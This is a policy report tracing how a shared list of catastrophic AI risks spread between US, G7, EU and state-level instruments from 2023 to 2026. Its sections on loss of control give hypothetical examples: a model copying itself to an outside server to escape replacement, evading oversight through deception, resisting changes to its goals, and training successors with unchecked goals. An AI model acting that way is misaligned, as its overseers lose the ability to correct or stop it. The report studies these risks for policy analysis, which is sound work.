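# How a shared list of catastrophic AI risks spread between governments and companies

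## What is the shared list, and what would show that it spread?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Since 2023, governments and companies have written many rules for these models, some binding and some not: statutes, executive orders, codes of practice, joint pledges, and safety frameworks, in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. This report calls each of these texts an instrument. A few dangers recur across the instruments: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model itself and, in some instruments, large-scale manipulation of people. This recurring set is the shared list. The drafters may have copied one another, agreed on a common position, listened to the same experts and companies, or separately reached the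 same view by looking at the same technology.

### Frontier AI and the dangers on the list

The models that count as "frontier" change as the technology improves. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union applied the word to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones at the time. Legislators need a more fixed definition, so they use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵, a tenth of that, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Above that threshold, EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term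 for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A model trained with a number of operations between the two thresholds can therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules without being covered by SB 53.

Weapons policy grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together long before anyone applied the grouping to AI. The worry is mostly that AI models could help people make or use these weapons. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), refers to models that make it easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use them. An example would be a model that coaches someone with no laboratory training through growing and releasing a dangerous virus.

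The cyber category covers models that find weaknesses in software and exploit them. For example, a small criminal gang could use a model to find an unknown flaw in a water company's control system, write the attack code and take control of the pumps. Models can reportedly already find such flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic released a model called Mythos only to selected organisations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the model's reported ability to find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. The same skill helps defenders, which the G7 countries noted in the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023.

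Loss of control means that a model acts without its developer or user being able to direct, modify or stop it. A clear case would be a model that learned its developer planned to replace it, copied itself to an outside server and kept running there. Some instruments name the whole category, and others name only part of it, such as self-replication.

Manipulation is the least settled entry. The EU's Code of Practice defines it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and its text is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. An example of manipulation would be a model that uses false names to hold a separate, tailored conversation with each of a million voters in the week before an election. Several earlier texts list disinformation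 instead, which is narrower because a model can also manipulate people with true statements.

American state laws include one more risk, which is serious crime that a model commits with little or no human involvement. For example, an AI agent that someone has left running might empty strangers' savings accounts.

### The main instruments, 2023 to 2026

The series begins with promises that American AI companies made to the Biden administration, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed on the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), and developers signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The EU AI Act's list is in the preamble paragraph that the European Commission's *Recital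 110* page reproduces.

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), and California, New York and Illinois then passed their own laws. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53; Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* marks the two "Identical". Illinois's SB 315 came later and builds on the other two laws, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client alert, calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to theirs. A new federal order, Executive Order 14409, sets up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, according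 to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

The table's entries come from the passage in each instrument that lists dangers, and passing mentions elsewhere do not count. Executive Order 14110 refers to disinformation in its opening but not in its definition of a dangerous model, so disinformation is not counted for that order. An entry marked "Not compared" is open, and the category may still be present.

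| Date | Instrument | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | US: White House voluntary commitments | Biological, chemical, radiological; no nuclear | Yes | Self-replication | No |
| Oct 2023 | US: White House Executive Order 14110 (rescinded 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oct 2023 | G7: Hiroshima Process code of conduct | Yes | Yes | Self-replication; training other models | Disinformation |
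| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, from the UK government; China and Korea among the countries | Biotechnology | Yes | Yes | Disinformation |
| May 2024 | Seoul company commitments, from the UK and Republic of Korea governments | None named | None named | None named | None named |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit ministerial statement; Korea among the countries, China not | Chemical, biological | No | Yes | Only as a way to evade oversight |
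| June 2024 | EU: AI Act, recital 110, on the European Commission site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disinformation |
| July 2025 | EU: Code of Practice, on the Future of Life Institute site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sept 2025 | California: SB 53, from the California Legislature | Yes | Yes, by the model itself | Yes | No |
| Dec 2025 | New York: RAISE Act as amended, in the comparison by Gluck | Yes | Yes, by the model itself | Yes | No |
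| June 2026 | US: Executive Order 14409, per the Federation of American Scientists | Not compared | Yes | Not compared | Not compared |
| July 2026 | Illinois: SB 315, per Davis Wright Tremaine | Yes | Yes, by the model itself | Yes | No |
| – | China: domestic rules | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |
| – | Korea: domestic rules | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |

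The list varied from one document to the next. The companies' promises of July 2023 did not mention nuclear weapons, which were on the list three months later. The ministers at Seoul left out cyberattacks, though these had been named at Bletchley six months before. The Seoul company commitments contain no list. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" and to decide for themselves where those risks become intolerable. Sixteen organisations signed at first, among them Zhipu.ai of China and the Korean firms Naver and Samsung Electronics.

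A "yes" can also mean different things in different rows. The cyber entries in Executive Order 14110 and the EU Code include models that help a human hacker. The California definition, as Gluck summarises it, covers only attacks that a model carries out "with no meaningful human intervention". The gang at the water company would fall within the EU category but quite possibly outside the Californian one.

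### Where the texts agree and where they part

The fullest side-by-side comparison of these rules, by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta for CSIS, covers nine frameworks: six US state bills (California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills pending in Michigan and Massachusetts), the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul company commitments, and a model law that Anthropic proposed to legislators. They found the most agreement on procedure. All nine have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks.

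CSIS found "more differences" than similarities in the risks covered. All the state bills cover CBRN weapons, as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with limited human control. Most also cover loss of control. SB 53 was the first state bill to do so, followed by Massachusetts, Illinois and the final version of the New York law, though the idea had been in federal policy since Executive Order 14110. The EU also covers manipulation and harm to fundamental rights, which the state bills do not.

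The European addition has two layers, which the table doesn't separate. The Code names four risks that a developer must always assess, the fourth being manipulation. As CSET explains, the developer must also look for any other systemic risk to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Code's examples of these other risks include risks to privacy, discrimination, concentration of power, and risks to the welfare of animals and other non-humans. Because the European regime covers rights harms through this wider search and not through the fixed list, the fixed list is much closer to the American one than a comparison of the two whole regimes suggests.

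The states also define catastrophe with numbers. California's SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an earlier draft set the figure at 100 people. New York, Illinois and Massachusetts moved to 50 after California did. Either the casualties or the damage is enough under the statute, and serious injuries count, so the threshold is lower than CSIS's summary implies, which mentions only deaths and joins them to the damage with "and". The statute does not count a fall in a company's share value as damage to property, and it excludes information that a model gives out if the public could already find much the same thing elsewhere. The vetoed SB 1047 had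 a damage figure of $500 million and a broader clause for grave harm to public safety.

CSIS compares these figures with the EU's definition of a "serious incident", which includes the death of one person, a serious cybersecurity breach, or a violation of fundamental rights. The comparison makes the gap look larger than it is, because the American figures are used to define which risks a developer must plan for in advance, while the EU definition covers what a developer must report after something has gone wrong. California has its own reporting rule for "critical safety incidents", under which a single injury is enough if it results from loss of control over a model. The two sides are therefore closer on reporting than the comparison suggests. They still differ on planning, because the Code describes its four risks without setting a minimum number of casualties.

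Six of the nine frameworks are bills from American states whose legislators read one another's drafts, and three of those six became law with nearly the same definition. The overlap among the frameworks therefore reflects far fewer than nine separate judgements.

### Resemblance, influence and correctness

Three separate claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence: that the lists look alike, that one list came from another, and that the list must be right because so many governments agree on it.

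The table is mostly enough to show that the documents share a core list of risks and differ beyond it. An earlier document influenced a later one if the later one would have come out differently had the earlier one been different or never existed, and similarity alone can't prove that. CSIS argues that the frameworks "evolved together" because the same companies, academics and civil society groups worked on all of them between 2023 and 2025, and it doubts that Europe exported its rules to America. This may well be right, but the evidence is mostly that the people and dates overlap, which shows only that influence was possible.

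The list is correct if these really are the gravest dangers from frontier AI and nothing of the same order is missing. Whether a drafter copied the list has no bearing on its correctness, but it does affect how much the agreement is worth as evidence. Ten doctors who examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis give much better reason to believe it than ten who read it off the same chart. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as proof that "a meaningful consensus has emerged". Three legislatures did agree to pass those laws, but the laws contain near-copies of one definition, so together they are little more evidence about the danger than one of them would be.

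### Diffusion and its rival

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. For example, a town council might ban smoking in restaurants a year after a neighboring town did.

The councillors may have changed their minds after seeing that the neighbour's restaurants stayed full and the staff were healthier. This is learning, in which evidence, including what happened to others, changes someone's view of the problem or of what works.

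Or they may have banned smoking without weighing the case for it, because towns they admire have bans and they want to be like those towns. Adopting a policy for this reason is called emulation.

Governments can also coordinate, adopting the same rule by agreement or because matching rules are valuable in themselves. The two councils might instead have agreed on a smoking ban together, because a ban on only one side of the boundary would send smokers to restaurants on the other. AI developers that sell one model everywhere have an interest in matching rules, whatever the rules contain.

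The last possibility is that both councils read the same medical findings about second-hand smoke, and each would have acted even if the other town had not existed. This is common cause, the alternative to diffusion, in which two governments adopt the same policy separately because they face the same facts. For frontier AI, those facts would be the models' capabilities. Mythos is the sort of event that could push many governments toward the same policy at once. But it came in April 2026, when the cyber category had already been in American and G7 texts for two and a half years, so it cannot explain how the category got there, and a common-cause explanation would need some earlier fact.

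The cases can overlap. If a health charity gives both councils the same draft bylaw, the two bans will match word for word even though neither town took notice of the other. Frontier AI has many such third parties.

### What each channel leaves behind

Text reuse, where one document copies another's wording exactly or with small changes, is the easiest sign of spread to find. Its strength as evidence depends on how likely two drafters were to choose the same words independently. "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear" is almost no evidence of copying, because any official with a background in weapons policy would write it. A long run of unremarkable words in the same order is much stronger evidence, and a shared mistake is stronger still. Even then, the match does not show which document copied the other, or whether both copied a third. Publication dates help only a little when,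 as in the autumn of 2023, three instruments come out within days of each other after months of drafting. Copied wording also does not reveal a motive. A legislator who has already decided to regulate may borrow a definition simply because lawyers have tested it.

Citations are more explicit. Recital 110 credits its list to unnamed "international approaches", and the EU Code refers to both recital 110 and international approaches. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the recommendations of the expert group that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. A citation shows that the drafters knew a source or wanted readers to think it supported them, but they may have added it after making their decision. Drafters seldom give sources in statutes, so a missing citation there means little.

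Title pages and lists of working groups show which people worked on more than one text. CSIS points out, for example, that the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California expert report and was a vice-chair for the EU Code. This links the two processes, but it is weak evidence that the list of risks spread between them, because Bommasani's group in Europe worked on transparency, not on the chapter with the list. Stronger evidence would be a phrase or category that someone had used before, that appeared in the second text after that person joined, and that no other participant had already proposed.

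Meetings leave participant lists, communiqués and signatures. These records show that China signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement. However, a signature shows only that a government accepted the wording at the time. Evidence that a declaration had an effect has to come from what the signatory did at home afterwards. Similarly, if a company signs a pledge, evidence of an effect has to come from changes it then made to its safety framework in line with the pledge.

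Joint technical work leaves a less visible record. Safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, publish test methods, glossaries and joint exercises. At Seoul, ministers also planned for them to share evaluation datasets. Industry bodies publish similar papers. If testers in several countries run the same tests under the same headings, those headings can become fixed without a vote in any legislature. A category that appears in testing documents before it appears in law would be a sign of this.

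The written evidence of lobbying consists of submissions to consultations, letters to legislators and published proposals. OpenAI's blueprint came after the three state laws that it recommends to Congress, so it cannot have shaped their definitions, though it might shape a federal one. To show that a submission had an effect, one needs the drafts from before and after it, and a change between them that matches the request, preferably one that no other group was asking for. Much lobbying happens in conversation and leaves no public record, so finding few documents is weak evidence that a company had no influence.

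If the lists were similar because of a common cause rather than copying, governments with little contact would describe the same danger in different words. New categories would appear after new findings about what models can do, not after someone else published a list. Countries outside the usual summits and expert networks would arrive at the same categories about as often as those inside them.

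## How did the wording pass from one international text to the next?

The evidence of copying between the international texts of 2023 to 2025 includes long runs of shared words and even a few shared mistakes, as well as similar categories. The G7 list of October 2023 is largely a reworked version of the list in the White House commitments of July 2023. EU legislators then put nearly the whole G7 list into recital 110 of the AI Act, with a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration in front of it. In 2025 the EU Code of Practice reorganised this material into four risks and kept little of the wording.

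### The clauses side by side

The quotations from President Biden's order come from the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order has two rows in the table because it contains two lists, one defining a dangerous model and the other setting out what companies had to report about their tests. The last row comes from Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code for the most advanced models.

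| Text | Weapons | Cyber | Self-replication and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" |
| Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register), definition, Oct 2023 | "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "evasion of human control or oversight" |
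| Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register), test reports, Oct 2023 | "lowering the barrier to entry" (biological weapons only) | "discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits" | "self-replication or propagation" |
| Hiroshima Process code, Oct 2023 | "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors, for weapons development, design acquisition" | "enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "'self-replicating' or training other models" |
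| Bletchley Declaration (UK government), Nov 2023 | "biotechnology" | "cybersecurity" | "unintended issues of control" |
| Recital 110 (European Commission), 2024 | "barriers to entry can be lowered, including for weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled" | "'self-replicating' or training other models" |
| EU Code, Appendix 1.4 (European Commission), July 2025 | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling" | "self-replication" and "autonomously creating or improving AI models", both under loss of control |

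### From the White House to the G7

Companies that signed the White House commitments promised to "red-team" their new models, which means having people attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The promise covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The commitments listed five topics for testing: weapons, cyber capabilities, tool use and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. The Hiroshima Process code lists seven topics for testing, and the first five cover the same subjects in the same order.

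The cyber entry is the best evidence of copying. The two versions share 27 consecutive words, from "vulnerability discovery" to the end of a caveat that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". Two groups of officials working independently would be unlikely to choose the same 27 words, even if both decided to mention defence. Before that passage, the G7 drafters changed only "cyber capabilities" to "offensive cyber capabilities" and "aid" to "enable".

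The phrase "barriers to entry" is much weaker evidence of copying on its own. Economists have long used it for whatever keeps new firms out of a market, and weapons specialists had a similar idea well before chatbots. In 2010, a workshop hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences identified scientific trends that could lower the barriers to bioterrorism. The words around the phrase are stronger evidence. Both weapons entries contain "such as the ways in which" and then list development, design, acquisition and use, in that order. The order is slightly odd, since people usually design a weapon before they develop it. The G7 version is missing the comma between "design" and "acquisition", which produces the meaningless phrase "design acquisition". This looks like a mistake made in copying a correct list.

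The phrase seems to have reached the G7 code from the American commitments, unless both texts came from an unpublished earlier draft. That is a real possibility, because officials were already discussing an international code before July. According to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, the Commission first announced that it would work on a code of conduct on 31 May 2023, at a ministerial meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. It then worked on the text with its G7 partners.

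The White House had also consulted other governments while developing the commitments. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published when eight more companies joined in September, names 20, including all six other G7 countries. Japanese or British officials could therefore have suggested phrases that reappeared a few months later in the G7 draft. Companies could have done so too, since President Biden and Vice President Harris had met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May. The commitments are the earliest of these published texts, but White House staff didn't necessarily come up with the wording.

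The administration wanted other countries to follow. It promised in the July document to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". In the executive order, President Biden told the State Department to encourage allies to support commitments similar to those of the American companies.

The G7 countries also added nuclear weapons, non-state actors, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that train other models to the list. They made threats to democracy and human rights a separate entry, and ended the list with the risk of a "chain reaction" that harms a whole city or community.

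### The executive order

Executive Order 14110 came out in the same month as the G7 code, but it paraphrased the July list, whereas the G7 code copied it. The order required companies to report the results of their safety tests to the government, whereas testing for the topics on the July list had been voluntary. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. These are the first four topics of the July list in the same order, with the weapons topic narrowed to biology. The continuity is no surprise, because the same administration produced both documents and the White House had called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in September.

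The order's definition of a dangerous model covers CBRN weapons, automated cyberattacks and the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The third element is not in the July list. The nearest entry there is self-replication, which is a separate danger because a model can copy itself on its user's instructions, and can deceive its supervisors without making any copies.

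Nuclear weapons, non-state actors and the word "offensive" appear in both the order and the G7 code but not in the July list. American officials helped write both texts, so they may have carried these terms from one to the other. But all three are common in security policy, and such short matches can't show which text came first. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024) argues that the G7's work helped shape the order, citing conversations with government officials who called that work "substantive and helpful". The order's two lists offer little support for a strong version of this claim, because they contain neither of the G7's more unusual additions, the risks of models training other models and of a chain reaction.

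### Two sources for recital 110

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 takes little from the July list. The United States and 18 of the 20 countries that the White House had consulted attended the summit, yet the declaration does not mention barriers to entry or self-replication, and it does not list types of weapons. The countries also agreed that each could classify risks according to its national circumstances, so the declaration did not commit them to a common list.

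Recital 110 of the EU AI Act takes its description of two kinds of risk word for word from the Bletchley Declaration: "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The recital then lists all seven entries of the Hiroshima Process code in their original order.

The recital also repeats the G7's mistakes. It omits the comma in "design, acquisition". Its entry on chain reactions matches the G7's for 31 words in a row, including "an entire domain activity", where the G7 drafters probably meant "an entire domain of activity". Nobody writing independently would make both mistakes. They also show that EU legislators worked from the G7 text or a draft of it, not directly from the White House document, which has the comma and doesn't mention chain reactions.

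The legislators also made their own changes to the wording. The G7 text said AI might lower barriers "including for non-state actors, for weapons development". The legislators removed the non-state actors but kept "including for", so the recital now refers to lower barriers "including for weapons development", as though weapons were one example among several. In the cyber entry, they reordered the sentence and lost the word "which", leaving "the ways in vulnerability discovery". They also cut the caveat about defensive uses, which the G7 had taken unchanged from Washington, so the recital presents finding software flaws as dangerous without mentioning that defenders need to find the same flaws to repair them.

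Members of the European Parliament who helped draft the Act told CSIS that the Hiroshima code had directly inspired some of the Act's sections. Their account alone is fairly weak evidence, because CSIS does not name them and the Japanese government, which held the G7 presidency in 2023, paid for the research. For recital 110, however, the matching text supports their account.

### How the EU Code came to rest on outside texts

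Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties of their own. Recital 110 describes what "international approaches have so far identified". The duty is in Article 56(1), which requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". CSIS quoted that phrase in 2024 from what it called Article 52.

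Appendix 1.4 of the Code links the EU list to outside texts. Its opening sentence presents the four risks as "taking into account international approaches pursuant to Article 56(1) and recital 110", which makes those approaches one of the list's stated grounds. The other three grounds are the Code's appendices on the types, nature and sources of systemic risk. The drafters departed from the G7 list, as they were free to do, because Article 56(1) requires them only to consider international approaches.

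None of these three passages names the international approaches it refers to, but the recital's wording points to the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration. The recital is weak evidence of worldwide agreement, because seven of its eight entries come from the G7 code rather than from separate assessments by several bodies. The Commission helped write that code, so the EU was largely citing its own document. The code's first five entries go back to promises by American companies.

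Some members of the European Parliament told CSIS that the G7 code was the best available starting point for the EU's code of practice. They also supported making the G7 code detailed enough to give companies that followed it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume they complied with the EU's code. The Commission instead appointed independent experts, who led the drafting of a new safety chapter over nine months.

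### From eight entries to four

These experts kept four named risks and moved much of the rest of recital 110 to other parts of the Code. Developers that sign the safety chapter commit to assessing those four risks.

| Entry in recital 110 | What became of it in the EU Code |
|---|---|
| Misuse and problems of control | Control became the named risk "loss of control"; misuse is part of the weapons and cyber risks |
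| CBRN weapons | Named risk |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Named risk |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | Possible sources of risk |
| Self-replication and training other models | Possible causes of loss of control |
| Bias and discrimination | Example for the wider search for other risks; bias is also a possible source of risk |
| Disinformation and harm to privacy | Manipulation became a named risk; privacy is an example for the wider search |
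| Chain reactions | A characteristic that can contribute to making a risk systemic |

A "source" of risk is something a developer considers when looking for dangers, such as a model's ability to operate a computer, not a danger the developer must assess separately. The European Commission text lists the "offence-defence balance" as a possible source, which partly restores the caveat about defence.

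The weapons entry had broadened by the time it reached the Code. From the White House commitments to recital 110, the worry was that AI would lower barriers, which mainly concerns people who could not otherwise make a weapon. The Code also covers "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", which would include a skilled team that could already produce a dangerous virus and uses a model to make it spread faster. The experts added accidents as well as attacks, and the release and distribution of dangerous materials. But the repeated word "significantly" sets a minimum that the earlier lists did not have, so a model that only saves a would-be attacker a few hours of research would probably fall below it.

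The experts reused "barriers to entry" in the cyber entry, though the earlier texts had applied it only to weapons. The clearest remnant of the July 2023 wording is "operational use", which still follows vulnerability discovery and exploitation. "Automated vulnerability discovery" also appears in Executive Order 14110, but security researchers use the term so widely that the match is weak evidence of borrowing.

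The experts rewrote so much that the wording alone would not prove where the Code's list came from. By 2025 "barriers to entry" was a stock phrase that they could have seen in many places. But the reference to recital 110 shows that they had consulted the older list. The phrase's American origin is therefore well supported for the G7 code and the recital, but only probable for the Code.

### How self-replication came under loss of control

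The White House list of July 2023 included self-replication only as an ability to test for, and had no general entry on control that would cover it. The executive order put self-replication in its list of tests and the evasion of human control in the definition, several pages apart. The G7 countries then added "training other models" to self-replication, and the countries at Bletchley wrote about control without mentioning self-replication or training other models.

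Recital 110 put these elements in one sentence. The Bletchley phrase about control comes first and self-replication fifth, with nothing to connect them. The Code's experts connected them by listing self-replication among the things that might lead to loss of control, along with self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and "autonomously creating or improving AI models". The last item is a broader version of the G7's "training other models". The experts also listed the ability to automate AI research and development as a source of risk.

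It makes sense to group these abilities this way because both matter for what they would stop people from doing. A developer can't shut down a copy running on a server it doesn't know about, and a model that trains its own successor might pass on goals that no person has checked.

Grouping automated AI research under loss of control works less well when the research stays under human control. Suppose a company's models follow instructions exactly and speed up its research so much that no rival or government can keep up. The named risk of loss of control does not cover this case, so the developer would have to find it through the wider search for other systemic risks, where the Code's examples include concentration of power.

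Of the risks in the Code, manipulation has the least precedent in the earlier texts, where the nearest entry is disinformation. The Bletchley Declaration also mentions the ability to "manipulate content", but that means faking a picture or a recording. The Code's entry is about manipulating people, and its wording doesn't closely follow anything in the older lists.

### The Code as a starting point for others

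When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter issued a statement calling the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and saying it "can be a starting point for global standards". They also urged the AI Office to take a much more active part in international discussions. They had spent nine months on the text, so they were not the most neutral judges of it. Their statement is good evidence that they wanted other governments to take up their work, including the list, but it doesn't show that any government did.

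The chairs had written the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 28 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, so signatories have a practical reason to organise their risk assessments around the four named risks.

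Executive Order 14110 was rescinded almost six months before the Code came out, going by the Congressional Research Service's date. The rescission did not affect the list's legal basis in Europe, which was the AI Act.

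## How did one state's definition become the law of three US states?

California's legislators wrote the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53. New York's governor then proposed replacing her legislature's version with California's text and largely succeeded, and Illinois legislators modelled their law on the other two. New York's drafters had already taken much of their first version from SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

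In the table, the Michigan and Massachusetts rows follow CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026.

| Version | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Crimes by the model | Loss of control | Killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, Aug 2024 (vetoed) | Yes | On critical infrastructure, including by giving precise instructions | Yes | No | "Mass casualties" | $500 million |
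| New York RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Yes | Only as a crime by the model | Yes | No | 100 | $1 billion |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | Yes | Including assistance | Yes | Yes | Over 100 | Over $1 billion |
| California SB 53, final, Sept 2025 | Yes | By the model itself | Four named crimes | Yes | Over 50 | Over $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Yes | By the model itself | Four named crimes | Yes | Over 50 | Over $1 billion |
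| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Yes | By the model itself | Yes | Yes | 50 | $1 billion |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 (pending) | Yes | With limited human control | Yes | Yes | 50 | $1 billion |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (pending) | Yes | With limited human control | Yes | No | 100 | $1 billion |

### The Californian bill that failed

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was much more demanding than the laws that followed. Developers of the largest models would have had to hire outside auditors, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, and any other harm of comparable severity. The bill's definitions set no numerical threshold for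 "mass casualties".

The bill's drafters treated loss of control as one way that the listed critical harms could come about, not as a critical harm in itself. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely. They would also have had to report any incident in which a model acted on its own initiative or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) escaped, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

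In his veto message, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. Neither objection was about the list of harms, so the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had little reason to drop it from his next bill.

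### How SB 53 got its final wording

The July 2025 draft of Wiener's second bill, SB 53, listed four "dangerous capabilities" of a model: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, conducting or assisting in a cyberattack, committing serious crimes with limited human intervention, and evading the control of its developer or user. The fourth made loss of control a separate category.

By September, Wiener had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. One change listed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee merged the dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. This grouped cyberattacks with crimes, and both now count only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The July wording would also have covered a gang that used a model to help write its attack code.

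They also narrowed the crimes from any serious or violent felony, as in the draft, to murder, assault, extortion and theft. They required the harm to come from a "single incident", dropping the words "scheme, or course of conduct". A model that stole small sums from millions of people over a year might therefore fall outside the law, however large the total.

The casualty threshold, by contrast, fell from more than 100 people to more than 50, which widened the definition. The combination of loss of control and "more than 50" can help trace later bills, because California's July draft combined loss of control with the higher number. Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025.

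### New York's first definition

New York's legislature had passed its own bill in June. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, used SB 1047's term "critical harm" and limited it to harm caused through CBRN weapons or through crimes by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention.

Nearly all the wording of the second route comes from California. Both bills use the same 32-word passage to set out which crimes count, except that California's "Penal Code" became New York's "penal law". They also share 16 consecutive words on the theft, release or escape of model weights. New York's drafters evidently worked from SB 1047 or a text derived from it, but left out SB 1047's separate cyberattack category and its clause for other grave harms.

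The RAISE Act mentioned loss of control only as something to test for. Developers had to describe how they would check whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. California's July draft uses the same nine words to describe a dangerous capability. The phrase is short and both bills went through several drafts, so the match doesn't show who used it first. But it suggests that the drafters in the two states, or people advising both, were looking at each other's work before either bill became law. SB 53 was the first state bill to list loss of control as a risk, as CSIS says, but New York's legislators had already been thinking about it.

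### New York adopts California's text

A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes to it in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul used this practice to replace almost all of the RAISE Act. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she opened negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, could not accept weakening the bill that much, and the talks stalled for a time.

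The sponsors won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, where California allows 15 days. They also got a new state oversight office and a requirement that developers describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, where California asks how they "approach" them. The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*.

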